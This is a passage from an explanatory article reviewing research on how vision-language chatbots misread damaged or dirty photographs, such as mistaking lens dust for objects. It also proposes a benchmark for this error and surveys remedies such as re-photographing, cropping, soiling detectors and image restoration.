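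In another experiment, Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy then fell by 31 percentage points with the lens obstacle and by 37 with water splash, while GPT-4o's fell by 4 and 6. Answers became more uncertain, and models sometimes replied that the image did not allow an answer. The researchers conclude that models can partly detect the damage but only report it when prompted.

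Another explanation is that the models relied on the question's mention of water. Telling a model about water on the lens may make its answers more cautious whether or not it has detected any, just as a hint about the number of football players can change its count. Mentioning water in a question about a clean image would distinguish between the two explanations.

Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, a competition entry. Their system, built on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, was 96% accurate under severe visual corruption and 67.4% accurate over all questions. However, it also received the dataset's own list of the objects in each scene, with their types, distances and movements, so it did not have to rely on the damaged pictures. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that the model can interpret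 such pictures. They also instructed the model to avoid "maybe", "likely" and "seems", but someone asking about a grey patch in a photograph needs to know how uncertain the answer is.

### What accuracy leaves out

Even when the answers are evenly distributed, accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in an answer's probability, such as those Lan and colleagues measured. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called BENCH-C to measure these changes. It has 849 multiple-choice questions, and each picture comes with 19 types of corruption, such as blur, noise, weather effects and changes of brightness, at five strengths. The 13 models tested are all open, so the researchers could read the probability each model gave to every option instead of asking for a percentage, as Borszukovszki and colleagues did.

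Their reliability score combines two quantities. C is the gap between confidence and correctness. If the model's first choice has probability p, C is 1 − p when that choice is right and p when it is wrong. S measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options, from 0 when one option has all of it to 1 when all options are equally likely. (It is the entropy of the probabilities divided by its largest possible value.) ΔC and ΔS are the changes from the clean image to the corrupted one, and the score is:

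RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term lowers the score when the gap between confidence and correctness grows. The second penalizes overconfidence and applies if the gap grows while the model becomes more decisive. The third applies if the gap shrinks while the model becomes less decisive, because Sui and colleagues regard that as a weaker kind of improvement. The score ranges from −2 to 1, and a negative score means the corruption made the model less reliable.

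Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 90% on a clean image and 50% on the corrupted version, dividing the rest equally among three other options each time. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but C rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the score is −0.4. A second model assigns 50% to the right answer on the clean image, then 90% to a wrong answer on the corrupted one. C again rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, but S falls from 0.90 to 0.31. This adds an overconfidence penalty of 0.4 × 0.58, or about 0.23, so the score is −0.63.

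Accuracy also hides changes that cancel each other out. The table covers all models and corruptions.

| Answer on clean image | Answer on corrupted image | Share of cases | Average reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | 0.462 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

Average accuracy fell by only about 7 points because newly right answers offset some of the newly wrong ones. Damage to a picture rarely adds information, but in a multiple-choice test, anything that changes a model's answers will make some wrong ones right by luck. Stronger corruptions helped more on questions the models had originally got wrong, but the harm on questions they had got right grew even more. Sui and colleagues interpret this as instability, not as a real improvement.

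They also emphasise answers that stay right while the models become less confident in them. That drop in confidence averaged only about 2 percentage points. Most of the harm came from right answers that turned wrong, which an ordinary accuracy test would partly detect.

Comparing models by the accuracy they lose can also mislead. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most, falling 11.5 points from 66.7%, while Falcon2 lost only 4.0 points from 44.1%. Qwen2.5-VL was still about 15 points more accurate on corrupted images.

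Sui and colleagues chose questions on which corruption had changed the answers of three small models, so these figures aren't estimates of how often models fail on ordinary photographs. They also note that the test doesn't cover camera artifacts. Blur did the most damage to answers that had been right, and the researchers suspect that the models need fine detail such as contours and small text. This would matter for lens dirt, since the soft edge of a mark and the thin rope behind it are also fine detail.

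### Errors that outlast the damage

The studies so far treat each picture separately, but a conversation can continue after a mistake. If the woman at the harbour cleaned her camera and uploaded a second photograph to the same conversation, that conversation would still contain the chatbot's earlier answer about the balloon. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) examined a similar situation with video in *DIQ-H*. They degraded some frames in more than 500 sequences and asked questions as each sequence went on. In their illustration, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in one degraded frame and still describes a blue truck when the picture is clear again.

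The hallucination rate in this test is the share of answers that the evidence doesn't support. The recovery rate is the share of mistakes that the model corrected by its final answer. GPT-4o had the best recovery rate of the 16 models, 78.5%, with a hallucination rate of 16.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro hallucinated slightly less, at 15.2%, and recovered from 75.3% of its mistakes. Phi-3-Vision had the worst results on both measures, with a hallucination rate of 31.4% and a recovery rate of 38.9%. Lin and colleagues also report LLaVA-7B's hallucination rate on undamaged sequences, which was 16.9%, compared with 27.5% on damaged ones.

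The degradation caused more errors, and many remained at the end. It is less certain that the earlier bad frames caused the remaining errors, because a model may also fail on the last frame if the question is hard. The recovery rate can't separate these causes unless the same model also answers the final question from the clean frame alone.

The exact figures are less dependable for two reasons. During the test, the software adjusted the amount of image damage based on each model's performance, so the models were not all tested on the same pictures. A small vision-language model also produced the reference answers, so some may be wrong even though the researchers filtered out those that seemed unreliable.

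The 12 types of degradation include glare, dead pixels and a fixed pattern of noise from the sensor. Like dust, the last two stay in the same place in the frame. But Lin and colleagues don't give separate results for them, and in most of the test the damage comes and goes. Dirt on a security camera appears in every frame until someone wipes it off, so a model describing the footage might never get a clear frame that contradicts its first answer.

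### Charts with blur, noise and missing parts

*Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models pointed out that something was wrong with a damaged chart. The researchers paired each of 100 charts with a list of statements and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro which statement was false. With clean charts, the models got 70, 76 and 88 right, respectively. The researchers then applied ten corruptions, each at a minor and a major strength.

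GPT-4o was right on 45 charts with major Gaussian blur, a general softening of the image, and flagged poor quality or asked for a better copy in 16 cases. Under major defocus blur, it was right on 54 and commented on quality in 20 cases. In total, it commented on the quality of 55 of the 600 blurred charts. It did not comment on the quality of any of the 1,400 charts with other damage, although noise, compression, large pixels, and changes of contrast, brightness or colour all reduced its accuracy.

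The other two models also flagged blur much more often than anything else. Their exact numbers may be unreliable, because the published results for Claude and Gemini are identical for three of the major corruptions, including the number of complaints. This may be a copying error.

When models didn't mention that an image was poor, it was not always because they could still read the chart. Shin and colleagues report that models often answered even when people could no longer make out the chart. Blur may simply be the kind of flaw that models have learned to comment on.

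Another part of the study tested damage more like a dust spot, affecting only a small area. The researchers hid up to 7% of each chart, choosing the parts that mattered most, such as labels. GPT-4o's score fell from 70 to 60, Claude's from 76 to 65 and Gemini's from 88 to 76. Hiding a similar area with a single block placed at random lowered GPT-4o's score by three points, Claude's by eight and Gemini's by one. With only 100 charts, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models often answered from what remained without mentioning that part of the chart was missing.

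The researchers also considered "spatter", a corruption that can imitate stains from water or dirt. They judged it moderately relevant to charts but left it out of the ten corruptions they tested.

### How close the tests come to lens dirt

| Study | Pictures | Damage most like lens dirt | What the score measures | Do the results show whether models noticed the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Real photographs of products | Blur | Correct product, brand and variety | No |
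| Xie and colleagues | Street scenes | Artificial droplets and a blurred ellipse | Quality of answers about traffic | Yes, mainly when asked |
| Sui and colleagues | Images from six earlier tests | Blur | Correct option and its probability | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Video sequences | Glare, dead pixels and fixed noise | False statements and later corrections | No |
| Shin and colleagues | Charts | Covered areas and blur | Finding the false statement | Yes, as a count of complaints |

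Models often give a definite answer when part of the evidence is missing, without mentioning the damage. This finding is the most likely to apply to lens dirt, since it appears in product photographs, street scenes and charts, and in models from several developers. The size of the drop in performance is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on the questions asked. For example, a dust spot in the sky would not make it harder to answer a question about the masts below it.

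Blur is harmful in most of these tests, and newer work also finds this. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks corruptions by the damage they do to several open models. "Glass blur", which resembles a view through frosted glass, was the most damaging at low strength for Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of InternVL3.5. Covering part of the picture also appeared in the ranking for some models, but lower down. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses 20 corruptions, including blur, noise and weather, to test models that reason before they answer.

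None of the five studies in the table scored whether a model mistook the damage for an object. The wet road and the speeding car are individual examples, as are the noisy photographs that models mistook for pointillist paintings in the earlier study of stated confidence. These examples show that a model can attribute damage to the scene, but nobody counted how often this happened.

This gap exists because the tests measure robustness. A robust model gives the same answer with and without the damage, so it should ideally ignore a smudge. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that models already cope well with many common corruptions because these appear so often in their training images. Smudged photographs are presumably common there too. But the woman at the harbour is asking about exactly what a robust model has learned to ignore. A high score on these tests therefore wouldn't show that a model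 could answer her, and training for robustness alone might even make that harder.

The newest commercial models in the five studies are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. The studies did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all came out in September 2026. The newer models may do much better on blurred products and damaged charts, but that would not show that they can recognise a mark on the lens.

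## How can the lens-dirt error itself be tested?

No published benchmark appears to score chatbots on recognising lens dirt or sensor dust. The closest tests score models on naming simulated image damage, and the results are hard to interpret. When Xie and colleagues asked which corruption a street scene had, the larger LLaVA-1.5 model was right for 79.8% of the images with motion or zoom blur but only 15.5% of those with something on the lens. The model may recognise motion blur well, or it may tend to choose that answer. In DistortBench, by Goyal and colleagues, every image has a distortion and the prompt describes the model as an expert in image quality, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would mistake a mark for a real object.

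A fair test would mix marks made by dirt with real objects and wouldn't reveal which was which. Researchers have published most of the necessary parts, including photographs taken through dirty film and a set of linked questions about artifacts. The test proposed below combines these parts, and nobody appears to have run it.

### A similar test for AI-generated images

The closest existing design tests for defects in AI-generated pictures, such as a hand with an extra finger. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 475 generated images with one obvious defect each. For comparison, it includes 356 real photographs of similar scenes and 119 generated images in their original state, before an AI tool redrew one body part badly.

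They asked up to four questions about each image, each in a separate conversation:

1. Presence: does the image contain an obvious artifact?
2. Meaning: which object or body part has the artifact?
3. Location: which of the boxes drawn on the image contains it?
4. Evidence: which description fits it?

The last three questions each have four specific options and "none of these". For a picture of elephants, the descriptions included an extra trunk and an unnaturally sharp reflection of the sun. A model that guessed would get all four questions right for 0.4% of the images. The table shows how often five of the 20 models, and three people, answered correctly.

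| | Defective images: presence | Defective images: all four questions | Real photographs: presence | Real photographs: all four questions | Original generated images: last three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 53.3% | 50.3% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 32.6% | 93.3% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 11.8% | 100% | 96.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 100% | 95.8% | 20.2% |
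| GLM-4.6V | 0.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 97.5% | 84.9% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed nearly every defect but also reported one in about half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed more than 95% of the defects. Either model could look excellent in a test with only one kind of image. Answers to the linked questions also show that Gemini 3.1 Pro often said "yes" without being able to identify the defect.

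Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on real photographs but almost always chose a non-existent defect in the original generated images. Much of this gap is probably because the models were instructed to treat any real photograph as free of artifacts, so Claude could answer correctly just by recognising that a picture was real. Human scores were high partly because Zhang and colleagues kept only items on which three reviewers agreed. They ran the commercial models in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

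### What would change for camera artifacts

A camera version of Zhang and colleagues' test would first have to drop the rule excluding real photographs, because that is where lens dirt occurs. Their test only had to separate defective pictures from sound ones, but a lens-dirt test must also include photographs of real objects that look like dirt.

The person who took the photographs would supply the correct answers, because they know whether a speck was on the glass. Reviewers would not have to agree on what a mark looks like, so ambiguous pictures could stay in the test. People should still answer the same questions, because their results would show which photographs contain enough evidence to answer them. If experienced photographers can't tell a particular dust shadow from a balloon, "I can't tell" is a good answer for a model too.

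The location question would work only for marks with clear edges, because a box is not useful when haze from a fingerprint covers the whole picture.

### The photographs

Each scene needs four versions: one through a clean lens, one through a lens with real dirt, one with simulated dirt, and one with a real small object where the dirt would appear. A tripod keeps everything else nearly the same.

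| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Clean lens and real dirt | Whether the mark makes the model name an object that it would not otherwise name |
| Real dirt and simulated dirt | Whether simulated marks affect the model in the same way as real ones |
| Real dirt and a real object | Whether the model can tell the two causes apart |
| The same simulated mark over plain sky and over ropes | Whether the model uses the scene detail that shows through dirt |

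Choi and colleagues' photographs through dirty films provide many of the pairs for fingerprints and water. They photographed still scenes using a tripod and a remote control, and made new films for each scene so that software could not learn a fixed pattern of dirt. They also took a picture through a clean film, which is the right comparison for the dirty one because the film itself can leave visible artifacts under strong light.

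Their films sit close to a phone lens, so they are less suitable for producing the small round spots most likely to be mistaken for objects. A tester could produce these spots by putting a dusty window in front of a camera, as in the NASA dust test, or by using a camera with dust on its sensor. A photograph of an evenly lit white card would record where the marks are.

The real object must have about the same size and tone in the picture as the dirt. A grey party balloon 30 cm wide would have to be about 3 metres away to match a speck's disc in the NASA test at f/11. Some of the balloons should be slightly out of focus, or a model could pass by treating every soft edge as dirt.

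Simulation lets a tester place the same mark anywhere in any scene. The formulas for attenuation, scattering and disc size describe light, so the tester should apply them to the camera's raw data, before the software adjusts brightness. If a speck blocks 5.6% of the light and the camera brightens pictures by raising each brightness value to the power 1/2.2, a common choice, the finished pixel values fall by only about 2.6%. Subtracting 5.6% from the finished picture would darken the spot about twice as much as it should.

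*RealityBench* (2026) is a test with computer-generated scenes of solar panels and vehicle repairs. Its software renders each scene with a phone's depth of field, then adds sensor noise, brightness adjustment, darkened corners and JPEG compression. The same order would suit a test of lens dirt, with a simulated dust shadow added before the noise.

### The questions

The model should receive each photograph several times, each time in a new conversation and with a different question. Asking "Describe this photograph" shows whether the model mentions the mark unprompted and what it calls the mark. Asking "Is anything wrong with this photograph?" hints at a fault, so it tests whether the model can recognise dirt when it has reason to look. The leading question, "What is this object in the sky?", is the one the woman at the harbour asked.

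The photographs of real objects also need a question that misleads in the other direction, such as "Is this dust on my lens?" Otherwise, a model that agrees with every suggestion would look biased towards objects. The exact wording can matter too, as Ullman found when he called ordinary pictures illusions. Goyal and colleagues used eight versions of their question for this reason, and a lens-dirt test could do the same.

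These questions should be open-ended. Multiple choice is easier to score, but it can suggest an answer, such as "dust", that the model might not have produced on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B reported an artifact in 20.6% of the defective images but chose the right description from a list for 51.6% of them. It often chose the correct defect for an image after reporting, in a separate conversation, that the image had none.

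Multiple-choice options can also encourage a confident guess. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) looks at multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly from enlarged tiles of a photograph but not from the whole picture, which had most likely lost the detail. Two Gemini models said they couldn't tell in 52% and 57% of these cases. When they did guess wrong, they always stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100. But when they had to read printed codes that were too small to make out, they claimed success or high confidence at most 14% of the time. The paper attributes much of this difference to the format, because a list of options always contains a plausible guess, while a code has to be exact.

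A lens-dirt test could use both formats, asking for a free answer first and then offering a list. If a model calls a mark a balloon in its free answer but chooses "dust" from the list, it can probably recognise dust but doesn't suggest it unprompted. If it answers "balloon" both times, listing the right explanation isn't enough to correct the error.

### The scores

A grader would put each free-form answer into one of four groups: it attributes the mark to an object, attributes it to the camera, says the picture isn't enough to tell which, or doesn't mention the mark. Four scores can be calculated from the first three groups.

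- Dirt called an object: the share of dirty photographs in which the model attributes the mark to something in the scene.
- Object called dirt: the share of object photographs in which the model attributes the object to the camera.
- Abstention: the share of answers that decline to name a cause, counted separately for dirty photographs and object photographs.
- Confidence when wrong: the average confidence that the model states for its wrong answers.

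Responses that don't mention the mark need a separate count, particularly when the prompt is "Describe this photograph". A description of a harbour can leave out a faint spot without being wrong, but the omission doesn't show that the model recognised the dirt.

Abstentions should stay in the total. If a model mistakes 20 of 200 marks for objects and abstains on 100, its error rate is 10% across all photographs but 20% across those for which it named a cause. Both rates are useful, but readers need to know which one they are seeing. Models can also differ widely in how often they choose a cautious option. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), models had to say whether an essential part of a picture was visible, hard to see or not visible. When the part had been edited out, GPT-5.2 chose "hard to see" 16.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1.7%.

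A model's stated confidence may not match its internal confidence, so for open models a tester can also record the probability the model assigns to each answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the two in two small models, using food photographs with six simulated phone-camera faults. Lens dirt is not among the faults, but the same comparison would work for it.

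### An invented example

Suppose that a model calls the mark an object in 20 of 200 dirty photographs. The measured error rate, p, is 10%, but another 200 photographs would probably give a slightly different figure. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, where n is the number of photographs and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model mistakes lens dirt for an object in 20 of 200 test photographs, the 95% Wilson interval for its true error rate is (0.1096 ± 0.0427)/1.0192, or 6.6% to 14.9%. By the same method, a model with no errors in 200 photographs could still have a true error rate of up to 1.9%.

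In DistortBench, the 95% interval for the human majority-vote score runs from 59.4% to 71.5%. The best model's score falls within that range, so the test can't establish that people were better.

The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent. If the 200 photographs show only 20 scenes with ten marks each, a few unusual scenes could produce most of the errors, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

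The example now adds 200 photographs of real objects and two more invented models. Model B labels every mark as dirt, and model C always answers "can't tell."

| Model | Dirt called an object | Object called dirt | Abstention on dirt | Abstention on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (10%) | 18 (9%) | 30 (15%) | 32 (16%) |
| B | 0 | 200 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) |

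If the test used only the dirty photographs, B would look perfect. GPT-5.2 showed a similar imbalance in *MissingBench-Verified*. It gave an acceptable answer for 93.2% of the original pictures, in which the part was present, but recognised that the part was missing in only 57.6% of the edited ones.

Combining the scores into one accuracy figure would not solve the problem. If 90 of every 100 marks that people ask about were dust, B would be right 90% of the time but would never recognise a drone. A would be right only 75% of the time, because it names the correct cause for 150 of the 200 photographs in each group. Which model is better depends on how much harm each error does, so a test should report the two error rates separately.

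### What could make the results misleading

An unrealistic simulation could make the task too easy or too hard. The study of small models, for example, imitates glare by multiplying the whole picture's brightness by up to 3. This leaves black areas black, whereas real stray light turns them grey. Real dirty films are more convincing, but Choi and colleagues compared them with dirt on a real lens only by eye, and only for fingerprints and water. Testers should therefore compare simulated marks with real ones in the same scenes. If a model mistakes 10% of the real marks for objects but 30% of the simulated ones, the simulated photographs can't be used to estimate its error rate.

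Models may also have seen published photographs in training. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) checks for this leakage by asking questions without their images. GPT-5.4 still answered about 17% of them correctly, often for legitimate reasons. About 36% of these correct answers were to maths problems that already contained all the numbers. The paper treats correct answers that seemed to require the image as possible signs of leakage.

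This check can reveal a question that gives away its answer, but it can't detect a photograph the model has memorized but recalls only when shown it. The safest solution is to take new photographs and keep them private. For the multiple-choice part, testers should also look for options that are easy to guess. *VisualOverload* (2025) gives an AI model the questions that most models answered correctly and asks it whether those models were lucky or used a shortcut.

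Grading free-text answers by hand takes time, but an AI grader can introduce its own errors. Xie and colleagues found that their AI grader's scores changed when it received more information about the question and the driving scene. In a lens-dirt test, the grader should receive the written answer and the known cause of the mark, but not the photograph, because it might also mistake the dust for a balloon and mark the error as correct. People should check a sample of its decisions, especially on ambiguous answers such as "a pale disc, perhaps a balloon or a reflection".

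Finally, a chatbot may give different answers to the same photograph. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and researchers often set it at or near 0 to reduce this variation. Zhang and colleagues did so wherever a model allowed it. A low temperature makes results easier to repeat, but people use chatbots with the ordinary settings. A lens-dirt test should therefore use those settings and ask each question several times.

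Repetition would also show whether a 10% error rate comes from the same photographs each time. Model A might misread the same 20 of the 200 photographs on every attempt, so a user who asked again would get the same wrong answer. Or it might misread each photograph about one time in ten. Five attempts would then produce at least one error for about 41% of the photographs, but asking again would usually expose the mistake. In both cases, the interval must be based on 200 photographs, not 1,000 answers, because repeated answers about one picture are weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

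## What reduces the error?

The most reliable remedies depend on the person with the camera, who can take another photograph to supply evidence that the first one lacks, while software can only work with the image it receives. Researchers have built tools for related problems, such as mud on car cameras and deformed hands in AI-generated pictures, but they did not test them on chatbots that mistake lens dirt for objects.

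### Turning the camera

To check a mark, the user can turn the camera slightly and photograph the scene again. If a phone's pictures are 4,000 pixels wide and cover 70 degrees from side to side, turning it by 10 degrees moves a balloon near the middle of the picture, and the masts below it, by about 500 pixels. A smudge on the lens or dust on the sensor stays in the same place in the frame. The zoom setting should stay the same, because changing it can switch the phone to a different lens.

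| What the mark does when the camera turns | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| It stays in the same place in the frame | Dirt on the lens or sensor, or faulty pixels |
| It moves with the scenery | An object in the scene |
| It moves in the opposite direction to a lamp or the sun | A reflection inside the lens |
| It disappears | A moving object, a particle in the air or a brief camera fault |

Walking a few steps without turning the camera is a poor substitute for turning it, because a distant object hardly moves in the frame and could be mistaken for dirt. Turning fails when the dirt is on something separate from the camera, such as a windscreen, because that dirt moves across the frame much as an object outside would. In that case a step to the side helps, because the nearby dirt shifts a long way against the distant scenery.

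Extra frames can help rule out explanations for an odd shape, such as the dark "jellyfish" that the Curiosity rover photographed on Mars in August 2023. The same camera had photographed the same scene 13 and 25 seconds earlier, and neither picture shows any trace of the shape, according to ScienceAlert's *NASA Spots a Bizarre 'Jellyfish' Floating on Mars. Here's What We Know*. The earlier pictures are evidence against both dirt on the lens and a stationary object on the hill.

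The earlier frames can't rule out something that moved into view. PetaPixel's *Alien Jellyfish or Camera Glitch?* (2026) reports that some people took the 13-second gap as a sign of a giant animal scuttling about at great speed. The best evidence against that is a perfect row of black pixels in the picture, with no softening at the edge, which astrophysicist Joseph Farah pointed out. A lens spreads even a sharp edge over neighbouring pixels, so this suggests the mark arose behind the lens. Farah thinks a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, struck the sensor.

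EarthSky suggested an electronic or transmission fault instead, since a pixel's value can change during readout, storage, compression or transmission to Earth. Cosmic rays usually leave bright marks in Curiosity's pictures, although ScienceAlert mentions a small black one in a 2023 video. The extra frames and the hard edge together make a cause inside the camera very likely, but they don't identify the fault.

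A 2022 picture from the Perseverance rover showed a black shape in the Martian sky. The shape appeared again in another picture that the same camera took that day, this time in the middle of a sandy landscape, as CNET's *Sorry, That's Not a UFO Flying Through the Mars Sky* describes. Justin Maki, an imaging scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explained that such "bad pixels" are caused by tiny pieces of debris on the camera's detector, rather than on its lens.

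### A plain surface and a cloth

Maki added that these specks generally show up only against the sky or another flat surface. A user can therefore photograph an evenly lit white wall and look for a mark in the same position. On a camera with an adjustable aperture, a narrow setting such as f/22 makes dust shadows darkest.

This check can still work days later. The woman at the harbour has only one picture of the grey patch, but she can photograph a wall with the same camera if nobody has cleaned the camera since. If a spot appears in the same place in the new photo, it almost certainly explains the patch. A photo without the spot would be weaker evidence that the patch was real, because the dust may have fallen off or the aperture may have been wider this time.

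Wiping the lens should come last, because it removes the evidence. If a mark in a picture of a wall disappears after a wipe, it was on the front glass. This comparison is less reliable for a picture of the sky, since a bird could fly away before the second picture is taken. A mark that survives the wipe may still be an artifact, such as dust on the sensor, which the cloth can't reach.

### What to give the chatbot

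Someone who still wants a chatbot's opinion can upload both frames, explain that the camera turned between them, and ask what could have caused the mark. Unlike "What is this object?" or "Is this just dirt?", that question doesn't suggest an answer.

SenseBench found that models did better when they compared two satellite images, which suggests that a second image would help, but those pairs did not include lens dirt. Starting a new conversation may also help, because a wrong answer earlier in the old one could influence the next.

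### Letting the model crop and zoom

When no second photograph is possible, a closer look at the first may still reveal more. The best-known success is the earbud that ChatGPT found among pale pebbles in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, ChatGPT requested more closely cropped images and marked the spot less than a minute after receiving them, so the user did part of the zooming. A Reddit commenter quoted in NDTV's *Man Turns To ChatGPT After Losing Earbud* credited ChatGPT's own zooming and "maybe" a filter.

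Similar searches have failed. Besides the user whose lost screw ChatGPT drew into the picture, TechRadar's *Someone found their lost Bose earbud in a field of gravel* quotes a person who photographed a shelf in a used bookshop and got titles that weren't there. PetaPixel's *You Can Use AI Chatbots to Quickly Find Things in Photos* (2025) describes a shopper whose mother found a novel in a bookshop this way. It also describes a user who asked ChatGPT to find *Of Mice and Men*, but ChatGPT highlighted a random part of the picture and later wrote that it had made up the answer.

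Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, measured the effect of closer looks under controlled conditions. Their method makes a model check its own answer. Software first calculates an uncertainty score from four signs:

- the model spreads its probability over many possible next words;
- its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, is scattered;
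- its answers differ when it answers the same question several times;
- the answer contains words such as "possibly".

If the score is high, the software cuts out parts of the image that received little attention, enlarges them and checks one narrow point in each, such as whether a fork is visible. It then revises the answer and repeats the process up to three times.

The researchers tested this on one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the hardest POPE questions, which are about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 80.6%. Without the enlarged crops it was 78.1%, so the crops accounted for about half of the gain. On 96 questions with free-form answers, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a difference of only about ten answers.

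Sanogo and Ardiccioni put the extra computation at five times in one passage and eight times in another. The time they measured per answer rose from about 3 seconds to 8.

They did not test lens dirt, and the method may work less well on it. The method concentrates on neglected parts of the image, but a user who asks about a mark has already directed the model to it. A model that answers "weather balloon" also gives fewer signs of uncertainty than one that answers "possibly a balloon", so the software may never check the worse answer. Sanogo and Ardiccioni found that enlarging helps mainly when a model has overlooked a detail, and much less when it has misinterpreted something visible. A dust shadow is visible, and although an enlarged crop could reveal its soft edge, asking "Is there a balloon in this region?" might produce the same mistake again.

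### Dirt detectors from cars

A separate program could look for dirt before the chatbot answers. Carmakers need such programs to detect when mud or water covers a driver-assistance camera. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector from Valeo, a car-parts supplier. A small neural network divides the picture into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and classifies the dirt in each as opaque, which hides the scene completely, or transparent, which blurs or distorts the scene but lets its colours through. The result can start a system that sprays the lens with warm water.

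People labeled the training data by outlining the dirt by hand in thousands of video frames. The researchers planned to release 5,000 of these images with WoodScape, a public driving-image dataset. The detector found about 99% or more of the dirty tiles, depending on the camera, but about 41% of its warnings were wrong for the front camera and 29% for the best camera. It often misclassified motion blur as transparent dirt.

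A tile can also be partly dirty, which makes a single label misleading. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile that a network scores as 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. "Clean" has the highest score, so the washer stays off, although the three dirt categories add up to 53%. The paper's network instead estimates how much of each tile each type of dirt covers, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

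Das and colleagues also report that a network labeling 16 tiles per picture was right for 91% of the clean tiles, 89% of the opaque ones and 58% of the transparent ones. The errors on transparent tiles matter less for a chatbot's purposes than the 58% suggests, because when the network was wrong it usually confused transparent dirt with another type of dirt. It labeled only about 1% of those tiles clean.

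The false warnings on 9% of clean tiles are a bigger problem. If these errors were independent, 78% of clean photographs would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain pictures, so the true share should be lower, but many would occur in the sky, where people notice strange marks. Das and colleagues found that the network often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. A car that gets a false warning wastes some water on a needless wash, but a chatbot could dismiss a real object as dirt.

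Small marks are also hard for this design. A round spot one twentieth as wide as the picture covers only about 5% of one of the 16 tiles, which is less than the network's typical error in estimating coverage. The smaller tiles of the 2019 detector would suit dust spots better, though its developers trained it on mud and water, not dust shadows.

A chatbot could receive the detector's result as text, such as "possible dirt, upper left". Uřičář and colleagues mention that modern phones already detect a dirty lens and ask the user to clean it, so some phones could pass this warning on with the photograph. It is uncertain whether the chatbot would check the warning against the picture. When Xie and colleagues mentioned water on the lens in questions about street scenes, models sometimes declined to answer, but they may have been reacting to the words alone.

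### Restoring the picture first

Another option is to repair the image before the model receives it. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output movements. The researchers trained a second network on 48,660 pairs of clean and artificially damaged frames to restore the clean frame from the damaged one. This network then repaired every camera frame before the robot model used it.

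All the tests took place in simulation. The table shows how often π0.5 completed tasks from a set called LIBERO-10, and how often SmolVLA, a smaller model, completed tasks from another set called Meta-World.

| Damage | π0.5 | π0.5 with restoration | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 58% | 47% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 40% | 43% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 33% | 41% |
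| Random noise | 87% | 79% | 28% | 35% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% | 20% | 41% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% | 21% | 32% |

The largest fall, from 90% to 2%, came from black lines over half of the image, which look nothing like lens dirt. The simulated water drops are the closest match, and restoration recovered most of the loss they caused in π0.5 but little of the loss in SmolVLA. Restoration also made SmolVLA complete fewer tasks with undamaged images and made π0.5 do worse under noise. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest running it only when a detector finds damage, but its success would then depend on how often the detector raises false alarms.

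The recovery from the black square deserves some suspicion, because the square hides everything behind it and the network had to fill the gap from what it had learned. It had trained on frames from the same ten tasks as the test, with the same kinds of damage. That is useful for a robot that repeats familiar work, but nobody has a clean training picture of what was behind the mark in the harbour sky.

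Faint dirt is easier to repair accurately than opaque dirt, because some of the scene's light still reaches the sensor and software can reverse the attenuation and scattering if it knows their values. Where the dirt is opaque, the software has to guess what was behind it. When a user asks about a mark, even a perfect repair removes the mark from the picture. If a restoration program misclassified a real balloon as dirt, it would erase the balloon, and the chatbot would accurately describe the repaired picture as an empty sky. The chatbot would therefore need the original picture as well.

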